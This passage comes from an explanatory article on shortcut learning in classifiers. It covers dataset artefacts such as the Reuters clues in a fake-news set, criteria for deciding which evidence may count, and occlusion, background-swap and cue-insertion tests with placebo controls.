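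With ordinary photographs, the effects were smaller. A classifier built on CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy. CLIP had used a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs, and when the researchers added a logo to every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5 per cent. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish more than to the fish. When the test contained only pictures with people, in equal numbers for each kind of fish, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent. An ordinary classifier trained with labels was generally more stable.

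Kauffmann and colleagues think the training methods are a major cause. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps it do that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and they can often do so just from a person in the middle.

Their most practical example comes from factory inspection. A simple program looked for defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones, and it missed 4 per cent of defective products. It relied partly on fine pixel noise unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed that noise, the program missed 26 per cent. The test on the original photographs had not shown that removing the noise would be a problem.

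### A fake-news test with 99 per cent accuracy

Commonly used test sets still contain shortcuts. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles on which researchers regularly report accuracies above 98 per cent. The real articles all come from Reuters, while the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. This is close to the extreme case in which every cow stands on grass, because the publisher almost determines the label.

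A classifier that saw only each article's subject heading correctly labelled every test article as real or fake, because the two groups share no headings. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. In an ordinary test split, 19 per cent of the articles also appear word for word in the training set.

Verma removed the headings, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the scores hardly fell. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For a simple word-counting classifier, it fell from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 most informative words, including "said" and the weekday names, which are typical of Reuters articles, and "video" and "featured", which are typical of the websites. F1 was still 0.926. The clues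 lie in how publishers write and lay out articles, and there are too many to delete one by one.

Verma then compared the best word-counting classifier with DistilBERT, a small language model, on increasingly different articles. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random fake item a higher fake-news score than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

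| Test items | Word-counting classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles from the collection | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles from the collection | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Articles on other subjects | 0.987 | 0.965 |
| Short political claims from LIAR, a different data set | 0.562 | 0.569 |

Testing on later articles, which many people would consider more realistic than a random split, did not expose the classifiers' reliance on publishers' style, because the style stayed the same. On other subjects, DistilBERT's score fell further than the simpler classifier's, although it had been higher on the random split. Its F1 dropped from 0.999 to 0.259 because it labelled almost every article fake. Some of that drop occurred because only 12 per cent of the test articles were fake, compared with 46 per cent before. With the original proportion restored, its F1 was 0.689, still well below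 the simpler classifier's 0.943.

On the claims from LIAR, both classifiers were less accurate than a program that always answered "real". This result doesn't isolate the effect of new publishers, because the classifiers also faced a new kind of text: the claims average 18 words and the articles 415. One independent researcher did the audit, which covers a single collection and one small language model. A larger model might do better, but nothing in this collection's labels would lead it to, because a model that judged truth would get nearly the same score as one that recognised Reuters.

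### Why the cases give no rate

These cases don't show how common shortcuts are. Researchers mostly found them by looking where they had reason to expect one, and a search that finds nothing is less likely to lead to a well-known paper. Kauffmann and colleagues call shortcuts widespread in models trained without labels, but they tested only a handful of models on tasks they had chosen.

A shortcut may also affect less than half of a model's correct predictions. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and the neural network tested on the same pictures did not use it. To estimate how often correct predictions rely on a shortcut, a tester would have to check correct predictions that were not chosen because they looked suspicious.

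Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tags in the horse photographs went unnoticed for almost a decade, even though the pictures were public and widely used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more systematic search, using networks trained to detect particular cues that could give away the label, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. These detectors found such cues in one of four collections of COVID X-rays, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had put together. Four collections are too few to estimate how common such cues are in general, and a detector trained to find differences in sharpness can miss other cues.

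## Deciding which evidence counts as a good reason

A program can search for cues that give away the label, but somebody has to decide which cues a classifier may use. Grass is a harmless cue for a camera that counts cows on one farm, but a bad one for a survey that includes deserts. A tester needs a written statement of what the right evidence is before failing a correct prediction for using the wrong evidence.

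Researchers give different reasons for objecting to a cue. Links between a cue and a label that a model should not use are usually called spurious correlations. Bell and Wang (2024) classified 287 papers on them in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but only 4 per cent of the papers relied on causation. In 44 per cent, researchers objected that the cue would stop predicting the label on new data, and in 36 per cent that it was irrelevant to the task. In 28 per cent they mentioned harm, and in 18 per cent they said that a person would not use the cue. Some gave more than one reason.

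Sometimes every objection applies, as with one pneumonia model that Bell and Wang discuss. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on patients during an X-ray, because the token's position differed between hospitals. In other cases the objections conflict, and the tester has to choose between them.

### The pixels of the labelled object

The simplest rule for photographs is that only the pixels showing the labelled object count as good evidence. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lists background, texture and secondary objects as non-essential. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) base their tests in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* on the idea that a prediction, such as "computer mouse", should depend mostly on the object itself.

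Suppose there is a keyboard next to the mouse. The rule treats the keyboard as irrelevant, but it does make a mouse more likely, and people use such context too when they can't see an object clearly. Probability theory shows how much it should count:

odds of a mouse = odds from the object alone × (share of mouse pictures with a keyboard ÷ share of soap pictures with a keyboard)

Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to be a computer mouse or a bar of soap, and that 60 per cent of mouse pictures but only 3 per cent of soap pictures include a keyboard. Seeing a keyboard raises the odds of a mouse from even to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. If the object instead looks clearly like soap, with odds of 100 to 1 against a mouse, the keyboard only reduces those odds to 5 to 1 against, and soap is still the better answer. This calculation assumes that, within each class, the object's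 appearance does not depend on whether a keyboard is present. A tester can therefore accept context as supporting evidence and still fail a classifier that answers "mouse" when the picture shows a keyboard but no mouse.

Under the pixel rule, a shortcut can also count as a good reason. A yellow ear tag lies inside the outline of a cow, but it is farm equipment, not part of the animal. The outline doesn't settle whether texture should count either, because a cow's coat is part of the cow.

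What counts as the object also depends on the list of classes. Bell and Wang show an ImageNet picture, labelled "tench", of a person posing with a fish. ImageNet has no class for anglers, so only the fish is relevant. If that class were added, the person in the same picture would become relevant too.

### Words related in meaning to the class

For text, Nguyen Tung and colleagues permit words related in meaning to the predicted class. Their definition is broad and covers pairs such as "penguin" and "Antarctica", or "pencil" and "paper". A text classifier can therefore use the place where penguins live as good evidence, while the pixel rule forbids an image classifier from using the ice behind a penguin because it is background. This difference in how the two standards treat context matters when comparing text classifiers with image classifiers.

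Whether a word is related to a label can depend on the sentence. "Bank" is related to economics when it means a lender, but not when it means the side of a river. The rule also doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" count as related, so the rule would allow a classifier to treat "excellent" as a sign of a bad review.

### Features that an expert accepts

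A third approach is to ask an expert. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. A program that learned rules from patient records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The labels were correct, and a held-out test would have supported the rule, because the held-out patients had received the same care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent asthmatic patients home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

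On one of the project's data sets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it. They also knew ways to remove the pattern from the network, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, such as that pregnancy lowers the risk.

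Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer model on the records of 14,199 patients. It gives each feature a score, adds the scores to a baseline and turns the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total score))

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of death of about 10 per cent. If asthma had a score of −0.5 (a made-up value), the probability would fall to about 6 per cent. If an expert changed the score to +0.5, the probability would rise to about 15 per cent. This correction would probably make predictions less accurate on held-out patients from the same hospitals, because asthmatic patients there died less often.

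The new model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing either feature. Experts can use medical knowledge to spot a suspicious pattern, but they may need data on how doctors treated the patients to confirm the suspicion. They can also review this model's 46 named features much more easily than the pixels of an X-ray.

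The expert has to know what the prediction is for. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that asthmatic patients do have a lower risk, but only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital could reasonably use asthma to forecast deaths under its current care, but not to decide who needs that care.

### Causes and stable features

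Some researchers would permit a feature only if it causes the outcome. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) distinguishes the causes of an outcome from its effects and from other effects of the same causes, and argues that a model built on direct causes will be more reliable in new settings. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) explains that using symptoms to make predictions means assuming that nobody will ever intervene on them. A model that recognises flu by fever, for example, may miss patients who have taken medicine to lower their temperature.

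Taken literally, this rule would forbid most image classification. A shadow on a lung X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, and a photograph shows a cow's outline because there was a cow in front of the camera. A more sensible test for images is whether a feature's link to the class stays the same across settings.

The evidence that causal features carry over better to new settings is also mixed. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, in both the original setting and new ones. The restricted models also lost at least as much accuracy as the others when moved to a new setting.

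*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some non-causal features helped because they were stable, while the link between several supposed causes and the outcome changed between settings. Measurement error may also contribute. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that when the recorded causes contain errors, a model also gives weight to other features. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports that causal constraints can improve predictions when the relationships among features change.

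The results on the 16 tasks are a good reason not to ban a feature merely because it isn't a cause. But the tasks used tabular data, not images, and comparing existing data sets cannot show what happens once a hospital starts acting on the predictions, which is when the asthma rule becomes dangerous.

Stability also has to refer to particular settings. As Bell and Wang point out, no correlation holds in every possible data set, and a link that survives a move to another city may fail on another continent. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and its pictures look slightly different:

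| Machine | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 80 | 720 |

A rule that answers "pneumonia" for every portable picture and "healthy" for the rest is right for 840 of the 1,000 patients, without using any evidence from the lungs. If the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone, the rule's accuracy falls to 20 per cent. Even if the link between the portable machine and pneumonia holds, the rule gives every bedridden patient the same answer, so the type of machine is the wrong evidence for a doctor trying to find out which of them have pneumonia.

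Applied to the three hard cases, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Keyboard beside a mouse | Portable X-ray machine | Asthma as a sign of low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the object | Forbidden | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| Related in meaning | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted |
| Accepted by an expert | Probably permitted | Forbidden for diagnosis | Forbidden for admissions |
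| Stable link | Permitted where desks look alike | Permitted while the routine lasts | Permitted while care stays the same |

Expert judgement does best here, but an expert can rule only on cues that somebody has noticed.

### The case for any feature that predicts the label

All these criteria start from features that people can recognise, but training makes no such distinction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if:

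average of y × f(x) over the data > 0

A useful feature tends to have a higher value for one class than for the other. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" states that a tail or ears are "no more natural" to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that networks can classify real photographs using patterns that people can't see. For each training picture, the researchers chose a class at random, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and used the class as the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the training set seemed full of mistakes to a person. The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures and tested the networks on ordinary pictures with the original labels.

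| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy. The bottom row addresses the possible objection that the alterations had added faint traces of visible features. In that version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible features would then label real dogs "cat" and fail the test.

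Some alterations fool a network without using a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes such cases as bugs in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the invisible patterns are linked to meaningful features, while others are artefacts of the data set. A tester might accept a fine pattern in an animal's fur but reject noise from one camera, even though neither is visible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features if they could recognise them.

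Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers will need to build human assumptions into training to get robust and interpretable models, and they do not tell testers to accept every predictive feature. Still, their results are a reason not to reject a feature only because people don't use it. For example, developers often want medical systems to outperform doctors, and a system limited to what doctors already notice would be less likely to do so.

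### The case for justified belief

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, start from the person who has to rely on the system. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

- The system works properly in that context.
- The person would be justified in believing that it does.

A new cancer detector could be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, but it can involve more than meeting the stated requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if fairness isn't a stated requirement.

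Nguyen Tung and colleagues adapt this definition to single predictions, calling a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. Plausible reasoning is not quite the same as justified belief, because an explanation can look reasonable without matching the evidence the model used.

The oncologist might also be justified in believing the system if it did well in a test on patients at her own hospital. The definition seems to allow this, since Kästner and colleagues describe explanations as one way to justify belief in a system. But the test only measures how often the system is right about such patients, so she still wouldn't know whether to believe it about the patient in front of her.

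### Where the two views part

The two views are closer than they seem on cues that will fail in use. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness relative to a particular distribution of data. Asthma was a useful sign of survival in the hospital records, but if hospitals sent asthmatic patients home, it could become a sign of death. The asthma rule would then be unacceptable under either view. Whether a correlation will hold is largely a question of fact, which testers can investigate with data from the places where people will use the classifier.

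It is harder to agree on whether a model should use cues that will keep predicting well. A predictive cue is good enough for a camera that counts cows, because nobody needs to challenge a single count. But a person affected by a loan or parole decision may want to dispute the reason for it. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but can't argue with a pattern that nobody can see or name. Ilyas and colleagues accept that as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A developer who permits these patterns therefore makes individual decisions much harder to contest.

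Which evidence a classifier uses matters even when a correlation is stable, as in Bell and Wang's example of software that detects abusive comments. Comments that mention some minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups are frequent targets. A classifier that uses the mention as evidence may gain accuracy overall, but it will also flag harmless comments by and about those groups. Someone whose comment is removed for that reason has a fair complaint, however accurate the classifier is on average.

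### What the tester should write down

The tester should record the decision about evidence before looking at any test results, or it will be tempting to permit whatever the classifier turns out to use. For a chest X-ray classifier, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted evidence | Shadows and other changes in the lungs that radiologists accept as signs of pneumonia |
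| Forbidden cues | Letters, metal tokens, the type of machine, the position of the shoulders |
| Conditions of use | Adults at two named hospitals; a doctor makes the diagnosis; new review if the machines or admission rules change |
| Who decided | Two radiologists, the developer and a patient representative, with the date and any disagreements |

The entry on permitted evidence should state whether context may support a prediction and whether it may be the only basis for one. If the tester finds a cue that is on neither list, they should report the predictions that rely on it as undecided until the same group has ruled on the cue.

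Naming the people who decided which evidence counts as a good reason matters because another group might reasonably decide differently. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the conditions a model has to handle. A developer working alone may not know that a hospital plans to replace its X-ray machines next year.

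## Altering the input to see what a prediction depends on

Once the tester has recorded which evidence a prediction may use, they can test what a correct prediction depends on. They take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, change only the permitted evidence or only the rest of the image, run the classifier again and compare the predictions. If the network still predicts "cow" after the tester has painted over the cow, something else in the photograph was enough for that prediction.

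The method works on any classifier because the tester needs only its outputs. But the tester has to know where the evidence lies in each picture. Painting over part of a photograph also makes it look unnatural, and that alone may change the prediction.

### Covering the object or the background

Tian and colleagues, who count only the labelled object as good evidence, built two metamorphic relations on this idea:

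- Object-corrupting test: when the tester covers the object, the label should change, or stay the same with less certainty.
- Object-preserving test: when the tester covers everything except the object, the label should stay the same.

For a correct prediction with a single label, they define certainty as:

certainty = softmax value of the top class − softmax value of the next class

The network gives the photograph of the cow 0.73 for cow and 0.22 for horse, a certainty of 0.51. Suppose the tester covers the cow with a grey rectangle. If the network then gives cow 0.80 and horse 0.15, the certainty has risen to 0.65 and the prediction fails the object-corrupting test. If it gives cow 0.70 and horse 0.25, the certainty has fallen to 0.45 and the prediction passes, even though the network still predicts cow with the cow hidden. The test is lenient because it flags a prediction only if the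 certainty rises or stays the same when the object is hidden.

Looking only at the labels, the two tests together can turn out in four ways:

| Object covered | Background covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | Label stays | The prediction depended on the object |
| Label stays | Label changes | The prediction depended on the background |
| Label stays | Label stays | Either was enough |
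| Label changes | Label changes | The prediction needed both, or the covering itself confused the network |

A tester who allows context as supporting evidence can accept a prediction that needed both the object and its context. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a test generator that treats a new prediction as normal after a change to a relevant feature and uses changes to irrelevant features to test robustness.

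### Results for 21 classifiers

Tian and colleagues applied both tests to 18 single-label networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and to three multi-label networks on 40,504 images from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. ImageNet includes a box around the labelled object, and COCO includes the object's outline. The researchers filled the region they wanted to cover with black, grey and white in turn, and flagged a prediction if it broke the relation for at least two of the three colours. They concentrated on correct predictions because the object named by a wrong prediction may not be in the picture.

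The table gives the lowest and highest results among the networks, with the share of correct predictions in brackets:

| Test | Single-label networks | Multi-label networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object-corrupting | 222 to 826 (0.6 to 2.0%) | 657 to 1,013 (4.7 to 5.5%) |
| Object-preserving | 3,634 to 6,622 (8.8 to 18.8%) | 4,732 to 5,028 (24.4 to 34.9%) |
| Flagged by both | 195 to 388 (0.5 to 1.0%) | 362 to 442 (1.9 to 3.0%) |

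The multi-label figures are higher partly because of the scoring. A prediction fails the object-preserving test if even one label in the set changes. If the set stays the same in the object-corrupting test, the prediction passes only if the certainty of every label falls.

The researchers conclude that each network made thousands of correct predictions from irrelevant features, but only the object-preserving test flagged thousands, and most of those predictions passed the object-corrupting test. For NASNetLarge, the most accurate single-label network, the object-preserving test flagged 3,634 correct predictions, but only 383 of them failed both tests. For the other 3,251, covering the object changed the label or lowered the certainty, so the object had probably contributed something. Many of these predictions may have needed both the object and its surroundings. The number of predictions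 made from the background could still be higher than 383, because the object-corrupting test is so lenient.

These percentages describe networks from 2021 or earlier, not current ones. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on backgrounds alone, and every model named the missing object's class more often than chance. Chance is only 0.1 per cent with 1,000 classes, so this result confirms that backgrounds still carry information about the class, but it does not show how often a model relies on that information when the object is visible.

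### What a flagged prediction is worth

Two graduate students checked random samples of the flagged predictions from three single-label networks and one multi-label network. They looked at the altered pictures and decided whether the covering had worked, so that the object was really gone in the object-corrupting test and really still there in the object-preserving test. The share for which it had worked is the precision:

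| Networks | Object-corrupting test (%) | Object-preserving test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-label | 64.1 | 96.4 |
| Multi-label | 78.2 | 86.5 |

At a precision of 64.1 per cent, about 641 of 1,000 flagged predictions come from pictures in which the object was completely covered. The margin of error for the sample of 654 predictions is 3.7 points, so the number probably lies between 604 and 678. Two causes explain most of the other cases. In 181 of the 654, the picture contained another object of the same kind outside the box. ImageNet's box often surrounds only one of several objects, such as one sweet in a shop full of them, and a network that still predicts "confectionery" is correct. In about 32 more, part of the object stuck out of the box. A tester who reported all 1,000 predictions as unreliable would overstate the number of valid flags by more than half.

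This precision measures whether the covering worked, not whether the network had relied on the background. The 96.4 per cent means that the object was still visible in almost every picture the object-preserving test flagged, but the network may have changed its answer because of the large black or white area around the object. Precision also does not measure how many predictions based on the background the tests missed.

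Tian and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy, this time including incorrect predictions. Removing the pictures flagged by the object-preserving test raised average accuracy by 8.8 percentage points for the single-label networks and 22 points for the multi-label networks. Removing those flagged by the object-corrupting test raised single-label accuracy by only 1.3 points. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving flagged pictures out when comparing models.

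That advice is doubtful, because the flagged pictures are harder to classify. MobileNet, for example, correctly classified 43 per cent of the pictures that the object-preserving test flagged and 83 per cent of the rest. The flagged pictures also differ between networks, and nearly a third of them were flagged for only one of the 18 networks. Leaving them out would score each network on a different test set, with many of the pictures that were difficult for it removed. It is safer to keep the full test set and report the share of flagged predictions next to the accuracy.

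### The size and position of the object

The tests flagged predictions more often when the object was small. Tian and colleagues suspect that networks rely on the background when the object contains too little information, and they advise caution when the object fills less than 30 per cent of the picture.

But the tests may explain part of this. If a ball fills 5 per cent of a photograph, the object-preserving test replaces the other 95 per cent, which could disrupt the prediction whatever the network depended on. The object-corrupting test changes only 5 per cent, so the network's certainty may barely change and can easily rise by chance. Both tests could therefore flag small objects more often even if networks used the same evidence for objects of every size.

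Changing the size directly gives better evidence. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut the labelled object out of ImageNet pictures and filled the gap by inpainting, in which a model invents plausible content for a missing region. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another picture. The results for ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.9 per cent on the ordinary pictures, were as follows:

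| Share of picture filled by the object | Centre, own background (%) | Corner, own background (%) | Centre, random background (%) | Corner, random background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| About one seventh | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| One sixteenth | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

For an object in the centre, changing the background lowers accuracy by 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest. Moving the object to the corner of its own background lowers it by between 3 and 10 points. The background therefore matters more when the object is small. A changed background can't explain the 20 points lost when the object shrinks on its own background, and some of that loss is probably due to lost detail.

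However, a random background may suggest another class. Fatima and colleagues also pasted nine breeds of dog and a turtle onto scenes from classes such as "volleyball" and "bobsled", which ConvNeXt-Base often recognised even without the object. With the animal in the centre and at its largest size, the model's accuracy was 83.2 per cent on the animals' own backgrounds and 45.4 per cent on these scenes, a drop of 38 points, compared with 12 for random backgrounds. A tester who replaces a background therefore measures the effect of the new one as well as the loss of the old one, and should say where the new one came from.

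### Inserting a suspected cue

A tester who already suspects a particular cue can add it to pictures of other classes and see whether the predictions change. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by adding the copyright tag to the picture of the sports car. A single changed prediction shows that the cue can have an effect, but the tester has to repeat the test on many pictures to learn how often it does.

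Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, call this rate shortcut sensitivity:

shortcut sensitivity = number of predictions that change when the tester adds the cue ÷ number of pictures tested

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and, during part of the training, added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to every picture of an automobile. They then added the same patch to test pictures of the other nine classes. Shortcut sensitivity averaged 0.335 over five runs, meaning the patch changed about a third of the predictions. For matched networks trained without the patch, it was 0.012.

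A patch can also change a prediction by hiding something or by looking odd. In the clean networks, this happened for about 1 prediction in 100, so nearly all of the effect in the other networks comes from what they had learned about the patch.

The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut with a little further training. Half of the new pictures showed automobiles without the patch, and half showed other classes with the patch, correctly labelled. The sensitivity fell to about 0.10. Training on the same pictures with no patches reduced it only to about 0.25, so most of the improvement came from examples that contradicted the shortcut. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent.

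In this experiment the researchers created the shortcut themselves. A tester who finds a suspicious tag in real photographs normally has no matched network trained without the tag, but can add a neutral mark of the same size in the same place and compare how often the tag and the mark change the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the letters. Shortcut sensitivity counts a change to any class, so the tester should also report how many predictions change to the class that the cue is supposed to indicate.

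A cue can influence a prediction without changing the label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore measure the change in the score of the predicted class:

effect of the cue = score with the cue − score without the cue

If removing the grass lowers the cow score from 3.1 to 2.0 and the horse score stays at 1.9, the network still answers "cow". The drop of 1.1 shows that the grass supported the answer, but we would miss this if we compared only the predicted labels.

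### A dark border on leopard photographs

Sometimes a tester discovers a cue only during testing. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, built image classifiers for quantum and optical hardware. These are not ordinary neural networks, but their predictions can be checked against labels in the same way. One of them sorted small photographs into ten classes, including leopards. In attribution maps, most of the evidence for "leopard" was along the edge of the picture. The top row of pixels in the leopard photographs was dark, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top row of the other classes.

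To test this, the researchers replaced the two-pixel border of each picture with the picture's average colour. Accuracy on leopards dropped to 10 per cent, and accuracy across all ten classes fell from 62 to 47 per cent.

The drop on leopards strongly suggests that the classifier needed the border to recognise them, but at least 6 of the 15 points lost in overall accuracy must come from other classes. The test set has 300 pictures, 30 per class, so even if the classifier had recognised every leopard before, losing 27 of them would lower overall accuracy by only 9 points. Because the pictures are small, the border covers 23 per cent of each one. Blanking it may have removed useful parts of other objects, or the flat frame may have confused the classifier.

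The researchers then trimmed 4 per cent from every side of the photographs and trained the classifier again. The border's median share of the evidence for "leopard" fell from 0.89 to 0.17, less than its share of the area. They call their results on the trimmed photographs exploratory because they had found the dark edge and chosen the trim by looking at test pictures. They later found the same dark edge in the training pictures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the test set.

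### When the damage changes the answer

The main objection to this method is that altered images can differ from the ordinary photographs networks learn from, few of which contain a black rectangle. If a tester covers the grass with one and the network's answer changes, either the missing grass or the rectangle may have caused the change.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that covering a small part of a picture, wherever that part was, could make convolutional networks, a common design for images, give a wrong answer. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the covering rather than to what was still visible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the paper's example of a flatworm. Whichever regions the researchers removed, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".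 "Crossword puzzle" is a fairly sensible description of a picture with many blank squares. A vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches, kept its answer or gave one that fitted the visible parts.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering unimportant regions of a medical image moved predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. A tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the covered regions to detect the tumour.

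Damage to a picture can also make a network seem to use the background when it does not. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined a photograph of a garden spider on its web, using a network whose answer could be read for each patch of the picture. The network labeled the patches on the spider "garden spider" and those on the web "spider web". When the researchers covered the spider, the web patches changed to "garden spider", as if the network used the web to recognize the spider. But when an image generator removed the spider and filled the gap naturally, the web patches stayed "spider web". The researchers then put the original covering on this spiderless picture, and the patches changed to "garden spider" again. The covering had caused the change, though the researchers do not know why.

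Some results stand despite this objection. The same study found that, for some ImageNet classes, every network design it compared nearly always predicted the class from patches of background, even with the object covered. For "bearskin", a tall military hat, the uniforms below the hat seem to be enough.

### Controls for unnatural pictures

A tester can repeat the test with several fills. Tian and colleagues compared their three colours with fifteen on one network, VGG16, and concluded that three were enough because the results were strongly correlated. The choice still affected individual predictions. With fifteen colours, the object-corrupting test no longer flagged 63 of the 232 predictions it had flagged with three, and the object-preserving test flagged 6,612 predictions instead of 5,394. Average accuracy may depend less on the fill. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, accuracy on objects removed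 from their original background varied little between neutral backgrounds.

A cow-shaped hole still has the outline of a cow whatever colour fills it, and a network can recognise that outline. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of models that identify individual jaguars, compared leaving a hole where the jaguar had been with filling it with inpainted jungle. For most models, the background seemed to matter less after inpainting, because the hole had revealed the animal's shape. The researchers inpainted every picture three times with different random seeds to check that the result did not depend on one generated background.

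Tian and colleagues had also tried inpainting, but their tool left traces of the object and took about 15 seconds per picture. Newer tools can still leave a shadow. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erased objects from photographs and asked 30 vision-language models whether the object was there. Excluding the pictures with suspected traces lowered the models' average reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed their ranking. Wang and Lu likewise exclude pairs of pictures in which the removal failed or left obvious damage.

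The most informative control is a matched alteration that should not affect the prediction. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* used placebo edits, which inpaint patches of background as large as the object and away from any labelled object. For two models, a placebo edit changed the odds of the answer by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, while erasing the object changed them by a factor of about 16 to 45. Most of the effect of erasing the object therefore came from its absence rather than from the editing.

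A placebo edit of this kind is impossible when the tester covers the whole background, because no other region of that size is left. The tester can instead paste the object onto a different background of the same type, as that study did with pictures of birds. Suppose moving cows from grass to sand changes 18 per cent of the predictions, while moving them to other grass in the same way changes 5 per cent. Then about 13 percentage points come from the change to sand, and the other 5 could come from cutting and pasting.

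Testers can also compare how often a classifier predicts each class before and after a change that should not affect its predictions. If it labels 40 per cent of a set of scans healthy, but 60 per cent after the tester covers regions without tumours, the covering itself biases predictions towards "healthy". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes such shifts in class frequencies as a standard measure of this bias.

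Finally, the tester can train new networks on altered pictures, so that the alteration is no longer unfamiliar. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, trained three networks for one of its classification tasks: one on the original pictures, one on pictures with a plain blue background, and one on pictures with a blue patch over the object. The first two did about equally well on pictures with and without the background, and both scored only about 14 per cent when the object was covered. The third also did badly, even though it had blue patches in its training pictures. The backgrounds in this task therefore seem to contain little that helps identify the class.

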